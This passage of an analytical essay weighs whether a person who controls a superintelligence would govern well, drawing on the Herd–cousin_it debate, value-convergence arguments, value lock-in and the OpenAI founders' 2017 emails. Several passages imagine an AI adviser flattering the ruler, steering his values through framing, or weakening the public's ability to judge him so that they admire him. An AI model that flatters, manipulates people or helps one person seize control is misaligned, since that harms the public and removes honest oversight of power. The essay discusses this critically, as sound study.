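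Even that handicap would eventually be decisive in an endless universe. But the race is finite, because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach them. Shulman also thought that computers could prevent the probes' goals from mutating by comparing copies and correcting errors.

Hanson agreed that this could work for a group that held a large part of the frontier at the start and was patient enough, but he thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a patient human. Another reader argued that if each star system had to use everything it had to fight off attackers, nothing would remain for happiness. Shulman thought the distances between stars would make attack less of a problem, and that a civilisation under threat could at least use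 up its resources quickly.

The argument shows that altruists can keep roughly the share they start with, a more modest claim than Christiano's. It applies equally to other goals. Instructions to build monuments to a dead emperor, or to punish copies of his enemies for ever, would take up no more room on a probe than instructions to make people happy.

### When one person has already won

All of these arguments assume that rivals keep competing. If one person secures all power, he can be as impatient as he likes. He could spend 30% of his wealth a year instead of 3%, because no thriftier rival would be left to outgrow him.

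In the wealth example, the patient group takes 230 years to reach half of all wealth. If somebody used AI to seize control after ten years, the group would hold 1.2%, so selection for patience would have had almost no influence on who won. Speed and a willingness to break rules would probably have mattered far more. Crawford's hesitant altruists would be most disadvantaged in such a contest, and fanatics could win it with few followers.

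One of Christiano's readers made a similar point about the transition to AI. Christiano's argument requires people to build systems that plan for the long run and keep their values, and to give those systems altruistic values, before too much more selection takes place. Christiano thought this was more likely than not, but less than 90% likely. He conceded that values could change in important ways during the transition, and that he had not addressed this.

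Selection could continue among a sole ruler's subjects. Hanson notes that under an autocratic government, people would be selected for winning its favour. If the ruler decides who may have children or make copies, then after many generations he could be surrounded by people who are afraid to contradict him and are also descended from those who pleased him most.

A ruler could also prevent such changes, and Hanson sees no other reliable way to preserve today's values. Stopping evolution would require a strong government over all of civilisation, and he thinks civilisation would then probably decline slowly until it met aliens who had kept competing. That government would be the greatest concentration of power in history, and it would preserve the values of whoever controlled it.

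## Whether secure control of superintelligence would improve or worsen a ruler

A ruler who had ended all competition could still change over the centuries. In 2026 Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, and the pseudonymous cousin_it debated this in writing, asking how risky it would be if a superintelligence obeyed one person or a few people. They exchanged private drafts for about ten rounds over a month, revising them in response to each other, and still disagreed when they published them. Both would prefer that nobody built such an AI, or that it followed human morality instead of anybody's orders.

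### Herd's case that secure power improves people

Herd thinks the saying that power corrupts describes a real pattern but gets the cause wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people are basically good, by which he means that they wish others well more than they wish them ill.
2. Circumstances shape how people act and, over the years, what they are like.
3. Past rulers lived in circumstances that bring out the worst in people. They had rivals, they and their families risked torture and death if they lost power, and their advisers had reason to lie to them.
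4. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have nobody to fear. He could learn the truth by asking for it and make his subjects rich at almost no cost to himself.
5. He would therefore behave better, and over decades he would become a better person.

Herd calls this last process purification. Much of his optimism doesn't depend on it, because a ruler who no longer feared a coup or believed false reports could govern better with the same values. When a reader questioned whether rulers would improve, Herd replied that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. He thought an average person's existing values, backed by great power and intelligence, would produce good results. That is closer to Robert Caro's view that power reveals who people are than to the claim that it purifies them.

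The claim that character itself would improve has less support, and Herd says the psychological evidence for it is only indirect. Several of the personality changes in the German survey of new managers didn't last, though those managers were far less secure than the ruler he imagines. Herd also uses "purification" to mean that a person's beliefs and values become more coherent, and he accepts that this would be very bad in someone whose values are bad on balance. For example, a ruler torn between pity for heretics and a wish to burn them could become more coherent by losing the pity.

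His main historical example is the last period of serfdom in Russia, which he says he knows about only from asking two AI models. He argues that nobles exploited their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous, and that some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced bankruptcy. He thinks few nobles were sadists. But even a few sadists can do great harm when nobody restrains them. In 1768 a Russian court convicted Darya Saltykova, a rich widow, of killing 38 of her serfs, after officials had ignored complaints about her for years.

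A commenter in a related discussion thought that power does make people sadistic, and that regimes are often crueller than their practical aims require. The commenter's example was Robespierre, who called for the abolition of the death penalty in 1791 and defended the Terror two years later. But Robespierre had enemies on all sides, who executed him in 1794, so his case fits Herd's explanation at least as well.

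### What Herd's odds depend on

Herd puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90–99% if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as they like. He puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% if that person is one of those most likely to gain control. These figures are judgements rather than calculations from data. He says he is very uncertain, has spent limited time on the question and found almost no other careful analysis of it.

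The bad outcomes come mainly from who gains control. Herd guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but accepts that such people are over-represented among the powerful. If sadistic people are 1% of the population and eleven times as likely as others to gain control, there is a 10% chance that the ruler is one of them. If they are fifty times as likely, the chance is about a third. Nobody has measured how much more likely they are to gain absolute power.

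Even a small chance of a horrible outcome could outweigh a large chance of a good one. If the chance of a horrible outcome is 10%, it cancels the expected benefit of the good outcomes when it is nine times as bad as they are good. If the chance is 1%, it has to be 99 times as bad. A ruler who wanted people to suffer, and could create as many victims as he liked, might well exceed both thresholds.

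Herd thinks a small group would be safer than one person. Suppose five people share control and decide by majority, and each has a 5% chance of being horrible. The chance that at least three of them are horrible is about 0.1%. This assumes that one horrible member doesn't make the others more likely to be horrible, and that no member can get rid of the rest. Several men shared the leadership of the Soviet Union after Lenin's death, and Stalin later had most of them killed. Herd's proposal therefore requires an AI that won't help any member against the others.

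### Why the size of the gap might matter more

cousin_it starts from the pattern that rulers have usually treated people worse the less those people could do about it, as when Leopold II treated Belgians far better than the Congolese. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, which a ruler with superintelligent machines wouldn't need people to collect. But the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, cousin_it points out, and this didn't protect them. Herd's answer is that settlers wanted their land. Someone with whole galaxies to settle would have less reason to take anybody's land, unless he cared about that particular land or about who lived on it.

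A ruler can also do harm while trying to help. In one of cousin_it's examples, a ruler who sincerely wants to improve everybody puts gay people through conversion therapy or tries to create a New Soviet Man. He isn't greedy, afraid or short of resources, so security and wealth wouldn't stop him. Herd expects basically good people to see that controlling others' thoughts is evil, but many religious rulers have been confident it was a duty.

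Much of the disagreement is about how fear affects a ruler. Fear of rivals can lead him to purge his generals, and Herd is right that secure power would remove this motive. But fear of his subjects can also lead him to feed them, and selectorate theory predicts that autocrats often govern worse once they are safe. cousin_it gives the example of India, where famines killed millions under British rule and stopped after independence. Like India's British rulers, a ruler with a superintelligence wouldn't have to answer to voters, but he would have enough grain to prevent famine.

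cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would have an honest adviser. Rulers have always liked people who agree with them, and cousin_it points to the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it in any way. A ruler who chose a compliant AI could drift into a world of his own, with an ever higher opinion of himself and a weaker sense that other people are real. Unlike the false reports that misled past dictators, this would gradually change what he valued.

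Herd answers that a system able to invent new weapons and strategies must be good at telling truth from wishful thinking, so it wouldn't flatter anyone by accident. The ruler would have to ask for flattery, for instance by telling the AI to soften its criticism, and Herd thinks that remembering the request would make it harder than usual for him to deceive himself. But he still wouldn't know what criticism he had missed. Herd concedes that people tend to avoid those who raise painful questions, and that this would lead them to tell an AI to be sycophantic. The experiments with flattering chatbots were too short to show what decades of softened criticism would do.

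The debaters also disagree about what would happen if most people had their own powerful AI instead. Herd fears that somebody would use one to build an unstoppable weapon, and that preventing this would take surveillance so thorough that whoever ran it would hold absolute power anyway. cousin_it expects defences to improve along with weapons. Herd may be right that one ruler is less dangerous than thousands of people with such weapons, but that wouldn't show that ruling improves anyone.

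### Comfort, status and the adviser's framing

One reader of the debate argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often re-examine their lives because something has gone wrong, usually after trying to distract themselves. A ruler with a superintelligence to entertain him might never run out of distractions. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, meets no difficulties and doesn't mature unless they ask to. It would be surprising if that child became a wise adult.

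The same reader thought Herd was relying on a small but steady chance that the ruler would ask for help in becoming wiser. Given enough centuries, he would then almost certainly ask. But he might ask for something else first, such as a change to his own mind that left him with no wish to improve. If *a* is the daily chance of the wise request and *b* is the daily chance of a request that rules it out for good, the chance that the wise one comes first is about

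*a* / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 1 in 10,000 and *b* is 2 in 10,000, the ruler has only a one-in-three chance of becoming wiser, however long he lives.

Herd agreed that improvement wasn't guaranteed, but said the ruler didn't need to care about moral consistency. He only had to tell his AI to make people's lives better, which he would do if he cared about their welfare even slightly more than he wanted them to suffer. This assumes he has no unlimited ambition that would use up the resources.

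Another reader pointed out that many people today are already physically safe and still worry about what others think of them, so a dictator might want to control the culture to protect his reputation. Herd called this a good point, but replied that social worries are much milder than the fear of torture, and that the easiest way to be admired is to give people what they want. He also suggested that a ruler could have the AI make everyone think highly of him, which needn't be very harmful in itself. This doesn't seem very reassuring, because to keep people admiring him whatever he did, the AI would have to weaken their ability to judge him, and he would lose his last honest critics.

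The AI could also steer the ruler without lying to him. An adviser that favors philosophical consistency would point out contradictions between what he said yesterday and what he says today, and offer to help him resolve them. Another could tell him, just as truthfully, that studying Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology would make him happier. Herd expects most people to end up with something like libertarian utilitarianism, wanting others to be free and happy but keeping a lot of resources for their own projects. The first reader thought this prediction was far too specific. If the adviser's framing determines which values the ruler adopts, the people who trained the adviser will have partly chosen those values.

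A third reader imagined a ruler who offers bad people "incentives" to reform, makes their lives hell if they refuse, and asks the AI to rephrase the policy so that he feels good about it. Herd suggested that the incentives could be pleasant, with more enjoyment for better behaviour. The reader replied that Herd had just started rephrasing the policy himself.

Who becomes ruler would also depend on what AI advisers say before anyone takes control. When another reader worried that good people would refuse to seize power, Herd replied that they would overcome their reluctance once an AI told them that the future would go much worse if they didn't. Yudkowsky had argued that people should distrust this conclusion when they reach it themselves. An AI's agreement would be further evidence only if the AI was a better judge than they were and would also have been willing to tell its owner not to take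 power.

### Whether a well-advised dictator would find the right values

Suppose the ruler's adviser is completely honest and he listens to it. It might then not matter much who rules, provided moral convergence works well enough, meaning that people with different starting values reach the same values after enough reflection. *Convergence and Compromise* gives several reasons to doubt this, but reports that a surprising number of readers of early drafts believed something like it. They thought that, under the right conditions, even a global dictator would work out what makes the future valuable, come to want it and mostly bring it about.

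People can want good things in two different ways. Suppose a ruler builds cathedrals across the galaxy because he believes that this is the best use of it, and his adviser convinces him that it isn't. He will stop if he wants whatever turns out to be good, but he will keep building if he just wants cathedrals. Philosophers call the first kind of desire wanting the good *de dicto*. A ruler who just wants cathedrals would want the good only *de re*, and only if cathedrals were in fact good. A wise adviser can redirect only the first kind of ruler, because it works by correcting beliefs. *Convergence and Compromise* finds little evidence that people today are especially interested in discovering what is good. They mostly want more of the things they already like, often including their own power.

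Another reason is that people may reach different moral conclusions when they reflect. People with most moral outlooks now agree on curing diseases and ending poverty, partly because health and money help with almost any aim. Once everyone is healthy and rich, someone who values pleasure and someone who values fulfilling people's wishes will want to do quite different things with the same galaxy. People also adjust their views to fit in. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler whom nobody can pressure wouldn't have this reason to agree with others.

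So far people have done very little moral reflection. The essay compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot and are still close together after ten metres, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. In a simple model where two people's values each move one unit in a random direction at every step, the typical distance between them after *n* steps is √(2*n*), or about 1,400 units after a million steps. If something also pulls each of them 1% of the way towards the same point at every step, they stay about 10 units apart however many steps they take. So even a weak pull could be enough to keep people's values close together, but some pull is necessary.

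Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, can argue that the truth would lead people toward the same values. *Convergence and Compromise* replies that the true morality would probably seem very strange to most people. A ruler who learned it could also ignore it, if believing a moral claim doesn't by itself make anyone want to act on it. If believing it does have that effect, he may choose not to learn the truth. Anti-realists deny that such truths exist, so in their view nothing outside people leads them toward the same values. Even two people who both end up wanting as much pleasure as possible might disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of mind should have them.

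A ruler may also refuse to act on what he would conclude after long reflection. You might suspect that after countless years of thought you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Politicians likewise choose advisers who share their views and ask them how to put those views into practice, but seldom ask whether the views are mistaken. A ruler could tell his AI to reason for a million years but forbid it to question his religion.

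These arguments concern a much more demanding goal than Herd's. *Convergence and Compromise* asks whether the future would achieve most of the value it could, and assumes that few possible futures do. Herd calls an outcome good if, roughly, the people living in it and many thoughtful people today would approve of it. A ruler could give everyone a long and happy life and still waste nearly all the value the universe could have offered. Herd accepts that this might be a moral tragedy compared with the best outcomes, though an enormous victory compared with failure.

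According to the essay, trade is more promising than convergence, because people with different ideals could divide the galaxies between them. But someone with the right values must have something to trade, and concentrated power makes that less likely. If one person in a thousand would reach the right values and act on them, a randomly chosen ruler would have a 0.1% chance of being such a person. The chance that a randomly chosen group includes one is 1% for ten people and 63% for a thousand. A sole ruler would, however, avoid the threats that bargaining groups can make against each other. According to the essay, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value.

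*Convergence and Compromise* uses a rough calculation to argue against seizing as much power as possible, even for someone who expects little convergence in values. Suppose nobody else's values will ever match yours, and you have a billionth of the world's power. Increasing your power a hundredfold would gain you only a tiny fraction of what you could achieve with all of it. If values do converge widely, you could probably do more good by working to make the future safer or better for everybody, and the essay recommends mostly acting as if they do. It makes an exception for anyone able to multiply their power enormously, so the calculation gives the least guidance to the few people who might control a superintelligence. The better argument against their seizing power is that their own reflection may go wrong too.

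### Locking in values or staying open to change

A ruler who thinks he already has the right values may want to make them permanent. Earlier rulers failed to do this. The pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but his own, and Egypt returned to the old religion after his death. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do any job as well and as cheaply as a person would make permanent values possible. It defines values as locked in if, before some point in time, many different values could have ended up guiding the powerful, but afterwards only a few could.

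Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only about four more years if people didn't age. Coups, wars and elections would still remove him. A ruler who had eliminated those dangers would gain much more from not ageing, because nothing else would be likely to end his rule.

The ruler's values could still drift from within, as could those of any AI that works for him and learns from experience. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, for an important decision, the regime could consult several fresh copies of the original mind, inform them in different ways, and have them debate and vote, which would cancel out random changes. If some arguments kept changing the copies' values, the regime could forbid those arguments or, in the extreme case, stop philosophy altogether. They think it more likely than not that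 a determined institution could practically eliminate internal drift.

They make an exception for the case where deep enough reflection leads everyone to similar conclusions. A regime could then preserve different values only by refusing to reflect, and a ruler who banned moral philosophy would be protecting his values from correction as well as corruption.

Herd doesn't expect rulers to lock in their values, because they would lose the freedom to change their minds. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that a ruler can do it gradually, making his regime stable for a few decades and then for a few centuries as he grows more certain of his views. He also has a selfish reason to start, because if AI speeds up technological and political change, he may need a much more stable society just to stay in power for the rest of his natural life. And to stay open to changing his mind, he has to choose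 not to lock in his values every year. If he has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of making them permanent, there is a 63% chance that he will have done so after a thousand years.

Leaving everything open is also risky, because good values can disappear too. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good for an institution to resist all changes except those made in a few ways it endorses, such as through votes or moral reflection. A ruler who let votes change his policies would give up some of his power, but if he allowed only his own reflection to change them, he would keep all of it and other people could only try to persuade him.

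A ruler who could edit his own mind could more easily become better or worse. He could reduce his vanity and make himself more curious, or he could remove his capacity for doubt. He could also change by accident, through small edits that each seem harmless. If each edit lowered his concern for strangers by 1%, a hundred edits would leave him with about 37% of his original concern.

He could guard against this by asking a saved copy of his original self to approve every edit. If the copy rejects anything that departs from its own values, this is another way of locking them in. If it hears the arguments and can change its mind, he can still improve for reasons his earlier self accepts. However, a superintelligent adviser might talk one copy into almost anything. He could have several copies hear the case from different advisers and go ahead only if most of them agreed. That would protect him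 against a slanted presentation, but all the copies could still share a fault.

### What leaders of AI companies have said about themselves

Some of the people who might one day control a superintelligence have discussed how much they trust one another with it. In 2017 the founders of OpenAI, then a nonprofit, were negotiating over a new company that could raise more money. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, Elon Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of perhaps sixteen people on which he would have about a quarter of the influence.

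On 20 September, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk and their fellow founder Sam Altman that the plan could give Musk absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk had said he didn't want this, but they feared he would keep control "despite current intent to the contrary". As evidence, they mentioned that he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They expected his intentions to give way as the company came closer to success, but didn't accuse him of lying about them.

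They had doubts about Altman too. His reasons for wanting the title of chief executive kept changing, and they didn't understand why it mattered so much to him. They asked whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it connected with his political goals. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had influenced their decisions and was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier. They had kept quiet, too, because they were afraid of losing him and Altman as partners. Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough.

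OpenAI released these emails while Musk was suing it, and chose which ones to publish. But ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes the passage about absolute control and reports that the emails emerged in the court case. They are unusually good evidence of what the founders thought, because Sutskever and Brockman were writing privately to people they badly wanted to please. The emails also mention Musk's earlier worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival laboratory DeepMind, could create an AI dictatorship. The founders more readily imagined one another as dictators than themselves.

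After the talks broke down, Altman said he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit to keep the moral high ground. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company that could pay investors a limited profit, under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI says it did this because it needed billions of dollars for computers. If so, the founders' incentives changed, though their values may not have. Even then, the stated intention to remain a nonprofit lasted little more than a year.

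By April 2026 Altman was discussing the danger in public. He wrote in a blog post, quoted in PC Gamer's *It has a real ring of power dynamic to it* (2026), that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things". In Tolkien's novels, the ring corrupts both those who own it and those who merely want it. Altman said he was comparing the ring to the idea of being the one to control AGI, not to AGI itself. On this view, as on Herd's, competing for power does damage before anyone has won it.

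OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote in September 2026 that if one person or company used an extremely powerful AI to press its worldview on everyone else, the results could be "extremely dystopian" (The Western Journal, *Sam Altman Warns a Super-AI Is on the Way*). At a conference, he said people were right to fear that some AI companies could gain too much power. In the same conversation, he said, "The world should trust that we are going to do the right thing" (TechRadar, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says 'the world is right to be afraid'*, 2026).

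He may well mean it, but someone who would misuse such power could say the same and, if Yudkowsky is right, be sincere. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he "could become a dictator if you chose to", because they could build a different one. Their argument didn't depend on knowing whether he would misuse the power.
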